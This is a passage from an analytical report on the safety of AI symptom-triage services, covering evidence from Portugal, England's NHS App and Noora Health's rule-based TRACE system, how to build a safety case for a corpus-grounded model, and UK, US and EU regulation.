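The clinicians were a weaker safeguard than the supervisors. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. This was partly because staff had to email the documents by hand, which a proper connection to the clinic's records would fix. But a service that relies on clinicians to catch the model's mistakes has to check that they read its output in time. Brodeur and colleagues mention a service with a tighter rule, Alan Health's chatbot Mo, where a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. That is quick enough to correct a mistaken GP appointment but could be too slow if the patient is having a stroke.

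### What patients did after using an app in Portugal

The study by Cotte and colleagues followed people after they had received advice with no clinician watching. Between November 2023 and October 2024, adults used a symptom assessment from Ada Health in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Participants reported what care they planned to seek, once before the assessment and again after reading its report, which listed likely conditions and recommended a level of care. The app showed links for booking appointments only after the second answer. The researchers checked CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and emailed a survey to people with no recorded visit.

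Of the 1,338 people who answered both questions about their plans, a third changed them straight after the assessment. Among the 717 people whose plans and later behaviour were both known, only 41% got the kind of care they had first intended. More people visited primary care than had planned to (42.1% against 16.3%), and fewer visited specialists (29.8% against 49.7%).

The headline result covers 382 people who saw a doctor outside the emergency department. A panel of CUF physicians judged 29.8% of their original plans appropriate, compared with 64.4% of the care they received. It's doubtful how much of that improvement came from the app's advice. Among the 363 people with ratings for their plans from both before and right after reading the app's report, the appropriate share rose by only about five percentage points. Most of the gain came later, once they could see which appointments were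 available. The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their minds because their symptoms changed. Six of the paper's eleven authors work for Ada, although CUF's statisticians audited the analysis.

This measure of appropriateness also has little to do with missed emergencies. Much of the change was from specialists to primary care, which saves money and time but rarely prevents a death. The 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department are more relevant to safety. Of these, 37 went somewhere else. Physicians could assess 29 of those 37 and found that 27 hadn't needed emergency care. The other two had pneumonia and a suspected broken wrist. The app had correctly recommended emergency care to both, but they didn't follow its advice.

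The paper's 93% for appropriate avoidance excludes eight people whom the researchers could not find and nobody assessed. Counting them, the share of the 37 who were wrong to avoid the emergency department is between 5% (2 of 37), if none of the eight needed emergency care, and 27% (10 of 37), if all of them did.

The app may also have under-triaged some of the people who made emergency visits. Physicians judged 95 of the 132 visits appropriate. The app had recommended emergency care before 39 visits, of which 32 were appropriate. That seems to leave 63 appropriate visits by people who had received less urgent advice. Some of them probably got worse after using the app, and a same-day appointment may have been reasonable advice at the time. But the study could identify these cases only because the patients went to hospital anyway. The study's discussion describes a fall in emergency visits,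 although in its own data more people went (21.2%) than had planned to (13.4%).

The researchers never learned what happened to 749 of the 1,470 participants, who had no visit in CUF's records and didn't answer the survey. Another 50 had managed their symptoms at home, and the physicians couldn't judge whether that was right because there were no notes to review. Cotte and colleagues argue that leaving this group out makes the app look worse, since staying at home is often appropriate. That may be true on average, but the most dangerous mistakes would also be in this group. Hospital admissions were hard to count too. CUF asks for a large deposit before admitting a patient, so many people go to public hospitals, whose records aren't linked to CUF's.

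### The NHS App

England is introducing AI triage on a much larger scale. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* describes a tool in the NHS App that adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then directs the patient to a GP appointment, pharmacy, A&E, community service or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians to help them prioritise. In a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. NHS England plans to extend the tool to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to every user of the app by April 2028. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways.

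A shorter phone queue helps people who can't get through at eight in the morning, but it doesn't show that the advice is right, because the queue also shrinks when the tool wrongly sends a patient to a pharmacy. Nor does it show that the practice had less to do, because patients may have sent the same requests online. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reported in July 2026 that NHS England hadn't published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had moved from phone to online, or whether total workload fell. Uptake is also uncertain. In a Health Foundation survey that Pulse cites, 49% of the public were willing to use the tool.

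The July announcement gave no results on safety, such as how often clinicians disagreed with the tool or how many patients needed more urgent care than it advised. It also didn't explain how the tool reaches its advice, including whether a language model chooses the disposition, whether the questions come from NHS Pathways or another protocol, and what happens when no guidance fits.

The clinician's role is unclear. NHS England says the tool can direct some patients by itself, but HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* reports that a clinician reviews a summary before the practice contacts the patient by phone or text. If a clinician reviews every case, the tool mostly collects information, and an error in its suggestion matters less as long as the summary is complete. If some patients go straight to self-care, the tool's mistakes reach them directly. The Sussex results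 can't be used to judge the national service until we know which arrangement the practice used and which the other practices will adopt.

### Why missed emergencies stay hidden

A triage service routinely records how many people use it, what advice they receive, how long they wait and whether they complain. Managers can use these figures to plan staffing and find software faults, but they can detect overly urgent advice more easily than advice that isn't urgent enough. If a patient goes to hospital unnecessarily, a doctor records that nothing serious was wrong, whereas a patient who stays home because the advice wasn't urgent enough appears only as a completed session. A manager who adjusts the system using only this information will keep seeing reasons to make it less cautious.

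Reported incidents don't correct the imbalance. Suppose that $U$ patients are under-triaged, that a share $s$ of them later appear in a record the service can see, and that someone connects a share $r$ of those records with the advice and reports it. The number of reports is then

$$I=U\cdot s\cdot r$$

In an invented example, one service has 200 under-triaged patients, with $s=0.25$ and $r=0.2$, and another has 20, with $s=1$ and $r=0.5$. Both receive 10 reports, although the first has missed ten times as many cases. Similarly, reports could fall because the advice has become safer or because staff have stopped filling in the form.

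Patients can't fill the gap because they often don't know that the advice was wrong. In a survey of American adults by West Health and Gallup, 11% of those who had used AI for health in the past month had received advice they believed was unsafe. That figure includes only advice that seemed unsafe to the reader, some of which may have been fine. False reassurance is the more worrying error, and patients may not notice it because it feels like good news. AXA Health's *AXA Research Shows AI Is Driving People to Delay Care* reports a survey in which 59% of AI users had put off seeking help after digital reassurance, compared with 23% of non-users. The insurer's figures don't show whether the delays did any harm, and people who use AI for their health may differ from those who don't.

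Triage system logs have a similar limitation. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* drew on 12,000 symptom checker sessions in which users reported symptoms of five life-threatening conditions. After an adjustment for over-triage, 53.5% of these users hadn't intended to seek urgent care, and 33.5% hadn't intended to seek any care. If the advice changed their minds, the benefit could be large. But the logs record only stated intentions, and some users may have answered without thinking. The logs can't show who had one of these conditions, who went to hospital, or who was ill but got mild advice because the checker failed to detect the danger.

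Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the software on people who will see a clinician regardless of its advice. Google's study did this, and so did *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, whose participants had already come for emergency care. Researchers can then compare the software's assessment with a clinician's for every patient. But such studies leave out people who would have stayed at home, the group a public service most needs to know about.

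To find missed emergencies, a service has to link each piece of advice to any ambulance calls, deaths, and emergency visits or admissions at any hospital over the following days or weeks. Clinicians need to review the serious cases, because a patient can deteriorate even after good advice. The NHS App should make this easier than it was in Portugal, since its users are identified and the NHS provides most emergency care in England. Some patients will recover from an emergency without going to hospital, so the service should also phone a random sample of those it advised to stay at home.

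This matters more when many people use the tool. Suppose that 200,000 patients each use it once a year, that half get non-urgent advice, and that one in 1,000 of those has an emergency. The tool would then miss 100 emergencies a year. Only about five would be at a practice with 10,000 of these patients, and doctors there might not connect them. By the formula used for Google's study, a study would need about 3,000 patients with non-urgent advice, complete follow-up and no missed emergencies to rule out a rate that high.

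## The safety case for confining a model to a trusted corpus

Before it opens, a service has to argue that its system is safe enough, without a year of linked hospital records to draw on, and plan what to check once patients start using it. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An accompanying hazard log lists the ways the system could harm someone, the controls on each and the risk that remains.

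A full safety argument for a grounded system needs several steps that the informal argument leaves out, and an approved corpus supports only some of them. The informal argument is that the advice is safe because clinicians approved the guidance and the model answers only from it.

### The top claim and its six supports

The top claim is that harm from wrong advice is acceptably low for a stated population, such as adults in England who have a new symptom and write in English. Good results for them would be weak evidence of safety for babies or people who need an interpreter. "Acceptably low" needs a number and a comparison, and the fairest comparison is probably with the phone line or search engine that people would otherwise use. Harm has to include the effects of over-triage on other patients, or a service could meet the claim by sending everyone to hospital.

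Clinicians also don't always agree on what counts as an emergency. Noora Health is a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Noora Health clinicians independently labelled 769 real messages as emergencies or not and agreed on 83% of them. With that much disagreement, a small difference between two miss rates may mean very little.

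Six sub-claims support the top claim. Some of the hazards below use the patient with the swollen calf.

| Sub-claim | Example of a hazard | Control | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus is right and current | A page keeps last year's threshold | A named clinical owner, and removal of old versions | Clinicians' approval of every rule, and test patients just above and below each threshold |
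| The system finds the right page or abstains | The calf message leads to the page on cramps | A question that separates the candidate pages, and permission to answer "none of these" | Recall on real patients' messages, and abstention tests with pages removed |
| The disposition follows from the page | The model records "a bit puffed" as no breathlessness | Code that applies the rule and asks about anything unknown | Under-triage rates on real conversations that clinicians have also rated |
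| The citation is faithful | The model answers from memory and links to the page | Software that displays the passage whose rule decided the case | Substitution tests after every change of model or text |
| The patient understands and acts | Someone reads "get seen today" and waits | One disposition in plain words, with any emergency advice first | Trials with real users, and follow-up of what they did |
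| Monitoring catches change | A supplier updates the model and its answers shift | A fixed model version and scheduled retests | Linked hospital records, and the time staff take to notice errors planted in a test copy |

Tests of the disposition should present each case in several wordings, because a single wording would hide any changes in advice caused by phrasing. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared models' triage recommendations with physicians', found that even strong models changed their advice when the patient's text varied in ways that made no clinical difference.

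Abstention can't depend on the model detecting that it lacks information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. As the patient's history shrank from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases in which the models detected that they couldn't decide yet rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. It seems safer for code to trigger abstention, for example when a question about a red flag has no clear answer.

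Each sub-claim needs its own evidence. Sivanathan and colleagues also describe a study of a decision-support system in 16 Kenyan clinics. The system's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but reviewers still found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often unsuitable medication or a missing diagnosis. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result, but a service that measured only agreement with its guidelines would have missed these recommendations.

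Incident reports are weak evidence for the monitoring claim, partly because governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents and most people haven't heard of the databases that collect such reports, as Reiter (2026) points out in *AI in Healthcare*.

### Eighty missed emergencies

Suppose a service handles $N=100{,}000$ contacts a year, a share $e=2\%$ are emergencies, and it misses a share $m=4\%$ of those. The number of missed emergencies is

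$$M=N\cdot e\cdot m=100{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.04=80$$

All the figures are invented, and "missed" here means that someone with an emergency doesn't seek emergency care, because the advice was wrong or because they misunderstood or ignored it. To use the number in a safety case, the service has to divide it among the sub-claims, perhaps like this:

| Where the service loses the emergency | Share of the 2,000 emergencies | Number |
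|---|---|---|
| The page is wrong or out of date | 0.2% | 4 |
| The search misses the right page and the system doesn't abstain | 1.0% | 20 |
| The system draws the wrong disposition from the right page | 1.3% | 26 |
| The patient misunderstands or ignores the right advice | 1.5% | 30 |
| Total | 4.0% | 80 |

On these figures, a perfect corpus would prevent four of the 80. The real shares could differ a lot, but the calculation shows why the safety case needs more than an approved text.

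Unfaithful citations and weak monitoring don't have their own rows because they mainly affect how long the other errors last. If the corpus owner corrects a page but the model keeps answering from memory, the four misses in the top row will continue. If a model update doubles wrong dispositions from 26 a year to 52, there will be one extra missed emergency every two weeks. A monthly retest might limit the extra misses to about two, while a yearly review could allow 26.

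Measuring a rate this low takes a lot of patients. To estimate a 4% miss rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.04\times 0.96}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}475$$

emergencies. At 2% of contacts, that means following up nearly 74,000 people. A service can't do this before launch, so it would have to test on a group with many more emergencies, such as people arriving at hospital, and then argue that the results apply to people at home.

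#### What abstention costs

The obvious way to reduce the 80 is to hand more cases to nurses. Suppose the service passes on the 5,000 contacts it is least sure about, and these include 90 emergencies, of which it would have missed 30 and got 60 right. The nurses catch 90% of the emergencies that reach them. If $r$ is the share of people who get through to a nurse, and those who don't get through stay at home, the new total is

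$$M=50+90\,(1-0.9r)$$

If everyone gets through to a nurse, missed emergencies fall from 80 to 59. This requires 5,000 nurse calls, or about 238 for each additional emergency caught. At ten minutes a call, nurses would spend over 800 hours on them.

If a third of the people give up before they reach a nurse, the total rises to 86, which is worse than not abstaining. Abstaining breaks even when 74% get through. It can do harm when the queue is long, because it also takes away correct advice from people the system would have sent to hospital. The service should have the system check for red flags before it hands over, and should also count the people who never reach anyone.

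The abstention policy also has to select the right cases. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an autonomous primary care system that withheld diagnoses when its confidence fell below a preset threshold. The threshold removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true diagnosis, which suggests that well-designed abstention can find many errors. But the system's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 87.0% of the excluded encounters, so most of the handovers would have been unnecessary. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence didn't predict its accuracy, so confidence-based abstention needs to be tested separately for each system.

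#### What over-triage costs

The alternative is to make the rules more cautious. Suppose the service sends 5% of the 98,000 people without an emergency to emergency care, or 4,900 people. A more cautious version sends 8%, or 7,840, and catches 20 of the 80 emergencies that the first version misses. That is 147 more needless visits for each additional emergency caught. This may be worthwhile if the emergency is a bleed in the brain, but the extra visits also delay care for other people, some of them seriously ill.

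A less obvious drawback is that the share of people sent to emergency care who need it falls from about 28% to 20%. If patients learn that the service usually exaggerates, more of them will ignore it. If just one more in every hundred people with an emergency did so, 20 more emergencies would be missed, which would cancel the whole gain.

Noora's results show the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms in real messages. Its old system asked a language model to judge each message against a flat list of danger signs. Its new system, TRACE, has the model extract symptoms and the patient's circumstances, then applies clinicians' rules in code. On 427 test messages, including 147 emergencies, TRACE missed about 28 emergencies, while the old system missed 64. TRACE also raised about 29 more false alarms, which is less than one for each additional emergency it caught. But a third of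 the test messages were emergencies. If only 2% were, the same change would add about 21 false alarms for each additional emergency caught. TRACE's 19% miss rate is also far above the 4% in the invented example, though the nurses at Noora read the messages themselves.

### What a fixed corpus makes possible

The best argument for confining the model is that people can inspect and correct a fixed corpus. Noora's clinicians wrote 231 rules covering 184 symptoms, whereas nobody can list everything a general chatbot might advise. Testing each rule with one patient who meets it and one who narrowly doesn't would take 462 cases, which a clinical team could check by hand.

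Confining a model to a fixed corpus also makes it easier to say what the product is for, because its maker can at least list the complaints it covers. Daria Onitiu, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that makers of medical language models have trouble stating an intended use, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management*. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) makes a similar case for narrow systems, arguing that general chatbots answer "even when caution or refusal would be safer".

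Errors are easier to trace as well. One message to Noora reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure was 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule applied only to women enrolled under high-risk pregnancy, and this woman was enrolled under general health, so the clinicians widened the rule. Another message asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother. The rules were fine, so that error went to the engineers. With the old system, staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time to find the cause of an error.

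TRACE also allows a comparison between written rules and code. Jagga and colleagues tested a version in which the model received the rules but still made the decision itself. It caught 83.7% of emergencies, compared with 81.0% for TRACE and 56.5% for the original system, and the difference between the first two figures could easily be chance. So writing down the clinicians' decision tree produced the gain in accuracy, and running it as code made the errors traceable. (For Janiszewski and colleagues, running the protocol as code also added some accuracy.)

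The other large advantage is that clinicians can update the system by editing text. Since TRACE went live in June 2026, they have added 48 rules without any retraining. The team had enough labelled messages to try training a model on the task, but decided against it because training would have moved clinical policy into weights that the medical staff could not read or edit.

Jagga and colleagues also count it as a benefit that clinicians can add rules without a full evaluation. This seems too lax for a service that advises patients directly, because a badly worded rule can send hundreds of people to hospital and a rule that cancels an alarm can hide an emergency. NHS Pathways runs test scenarios on every change. Rules in code run in a fraction of a second, so rerunning every old test case after each change would take almost no time or money.

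Who is responsible for the system is a separate question from who owns the text. NHS Digital wrote a safety case for technical instructions that let urgent care systems exchange decision support. *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* states that NHS Digital's clinical safety group endorsed the approach but took on no risk by doing so. The risk stays with the manufacturers who build on the instructions and the organisations that use the result. A workable arrangement would name one person who approves the text, another who is responsible for the software and a third, at the service, who can switch it off.

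### Objections and replies

#### Gaps in the corpus

No corpus covers everything. A woman wrote to Noora that her operation date had passed and nine months were complete. TRACE's vocabulary had no symptom for an overdue pregnancy, so TRACE extracted nothing, applied no rule, and classed the message as not an emergency. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE will miss any emergency whose symptoms aren't in its vocabulary. A nurse who reads the message can still catch the emergency, but a patient using the system alone would receive false reassurance.

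The remedy is to abstain when no rule applies, and to check every message against fixed red-flag rules before any search. Rules for chest pain, sudden weakness, severe bleeding and trouble breathing would apply even when no page matches. They cover the most dangerous gaps reasonably well, though they produce false alarms, as with the message about the baby's lungs. They wouldn't have caught the overdue pregnancy. The handover is the only protection in cases like that, so the service has to staff it.

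#### Useful knowledge that the model can't use

Models contain a great deal of information that isn't in any set of patient pages. A system strictly restricted to those pages might miss a warning sign the model would otherwise have recognised, and people with rare diseases would probably be worst affected.

The constraint limits what the system may advise, but the model still needs much of that knowledge to understand the patient. Noora's messages come in seven languages, and families describe a seizure as "fits" or, in Hindi written with Roman letters, "jhatkay".

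A service can go further and let the model's knowledge work in one direction. Let $u_c$ be the urgency that the corpus gives and $u_r$ the urgency from the red-flag rules, with higher numbers for more urgent care. The advice is then

$$u=\max(u_c,u_r)$$

The model may send a case to a nurse if it identifies a possible danger that neither has covered, but it may never lower $u$. This seems the best compromise, although nurses would get 2,940 extra calls if the model raised a false concern for only 3% of the 98,000 people without an emergency. The model should therefore have to name the possible danger, so that the service can find out which concerns justify a call to a nurse.

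#### Citations that lend trust they haven't earned

In the substitution experiments, most models attached citations to facts from memory about as often as to facts from the text, so a link to an NHS page can make an answer look official even when its facts came from the model's memory.

If code chooses the disposition, the same code can show the exact passage behind the rule it applied, so the model doesn't have to produce the citation. The citation then records how the disposition was chosen, but it isn't evidence that the model understood the patient. Displaying the patient's recorded answers next to the passage ("You told us: no chest pain, no breathlessness") would let people correct a misunderstanding, which is probably more useful to them than a link.

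#### Faithful repetition of a wrong page

An error in a fixed corpus affects every patient it applies to. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 emergencies depend on one rule and someone types the wrong number into it. Nurses who each got the rule wrong 10% of the time would miss about four of those emergencies, while the software could miss all 40. The service can't rely on the model to flag the error, because models' answers mostly followed false evidence when researchers supplied it.

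However, a uniform error is easier to find by testing each threshold, and it can be undone with a single edit. If the system records which version of which rule decided each case, the service can also call back the people who received the wrong advice. It could not do that for a rule that a nurse had misremembered or for an answer from a model's weights. If different clinicians maintain the red-flag rules and the pages, a typing mistake in one also won't appear in the other.

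This reply holds only if the service runs the tests and keeps the records. Otherwise, a model confined to a fixed corpus will repeat its mistakes more consistently than a nurse would.

#### A human who doesn't catch the error

Several of these replies depend on a person to catch the model's errors, and people don't do that reliably. In the Kenyan study, clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of the encounters where it appeared. Someone who sees the model's recommendation first may just agree with it. After a handover, the nurse should probably read the patient's words and form a view before seeing the system's suggestion.

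Noora's live results raise a related doubt about using staff feedback as evidence. Nurses marked 17.8% of TRACE's emergency flags as false alarms, whereas 38% of its flags on the test set were false according to clinicians' labels. The test set should have had the smaller share of false alarms, because emergencies seem to be more common there than among ordinary messages. The most likely explanation is that busy nurses don't mark every false alarm. If so, the lack of any reported increase in missed emergencies is also weak evidence. Noora plans to check the accuracy of the nurses' corrections and to run a randomised trial of the whole chatbot.

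### Who asks for a safety case

#### England's clinical safety standards

Two NHS standards call for a safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. A manufacturer has to manage clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England reviews a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log before it authorises the release of products that go through its own assurance process (NHS England, *Clinical Safety*).

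Both standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. Their legal force is changing. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards, in force from July 2025, and extended the powers to IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the two standards. Its consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026.

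NHS England itself lists AI among the technologies that the current standards don't adequately address. Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that the standards assume software behaves consistently and that testing reveals all its risks. A language model can give different answers to the same message, as *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) also notes. This is another reason to run the rules in code. Code behaves predictably, so the existing methods suit it, and the new kinds of evidence can focus on how the model interprets the patient's messages.

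Published safety cases cover simpler products than triage chatbots. Concentric Health's *Clinical safety case report* covers an app that records patients' consent to treatment. It assigns each hazard a risk category and notes that two hazards apply only to certain deployments. The NHS Digital report on urgent care is closer in subject, but it covers data exchange between systems and excludes the products that people build with it. No supplier of a patient-facing triage chatbot appears to have published a full safety case or hazard log. NHS England announced that it was expanding the NHS App tool but gave no safety results in the announcement.

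The nearest public equivalent may be *MATRIX* (2025), a framework for testing clinical chatbots against a structured set of hazards. *MATRIX* tested five language model agents in 2,100 simulated conversations covering 14 hazard scenarios. A supplier could use its set of hazards as a starting point. But the patients were simulated, so the tests can't support the claim that real patients understand and act on the advice.

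#### UK medical device law

A triage chatbot may also be a medical device. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and NHS Pathways is a Class 1 device. Device makers commonly follow ISO 14971, an international standard that NHS guidance on digital regulation describes as the basis of what regulators expect. It requires them to identify hazards, control them and document the remaining risk, so much of the same work can be used for DCB0129. DCB0160 adds an analysis by the organisation that uses the product, which knows how long its phone queue is and what happens after the chatbot abstains.

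#### The US Food and Drug Administration

American law exempts decision-support software from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. Two of these are that the software supports a health care professional and that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients therefore can't qualify. For example, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) classifies a tool that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes as a device, partly because its user isn't a professional. Software that supports a nurse can still be a device. The same guidance treats software that detects a stroke or sepsis and alerts a professional as a device, because it gives a specific directive for an urgent decision.

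FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for every device, however. The 2022 text of its policy on device software, archived on a U.S. government page, lists among the exceptions software that takes a user through a questionnaire about symptoms and recommends the most suitable type of health care facility. That describes a rule-based symptom checker well, but it less clearly covers a model that writes open-ended advice. FDA may also change the policy, which is among its guidance priorities for 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. A disclaimer isn't a reliable way to avoid regulation either. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that a maker's statement alone isn't enough.

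In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper would grade risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks as high risk, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rank, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance. FDA also suggests that advice to patients may carry more risk than advice to clinicians, since patients are less able to judge it, and that both under-triage and over-triage are safety problems.

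The paper's ideas about evidence fit the sub-claims fairly well. One option is "shadow deployment", which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as running the software on live cases without letting it affect anyone's care. For a triage service, this could test whether the system finds the right page and disposition, but not what patients would do with the advice. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be a poor trade for triage unless the monitoring can find people who stayed at home.

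None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on 19 October 2026. But FDA has already cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model talks to patients. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes it as the first of its kind. Innolitics describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", under a clinician's supervision. The executing systems for triage have much the same design, so at least one regulator has accepted this structure for a narrow use.

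#### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after launch. To comply, a provider would need most of the evidence that goes into a safety case, although the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

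These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). They take effect for AI in medical devices on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers considered moving medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime but decided against it, so makers will have to satisfy both the Act and device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

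The date that applies to a public symptom service depends on how the law classifies it. MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act Omnibus Amendment 2026 Medical Device Impact Guide* puts triage algorithms under Annex III if they aren't certified as medical devices. A chatbot that tells patients what care to seek would often count as a device under EU law, in which case the 2028 date would likely apply. Device law, including its requirements for risk management and clinical evidence, already applies.
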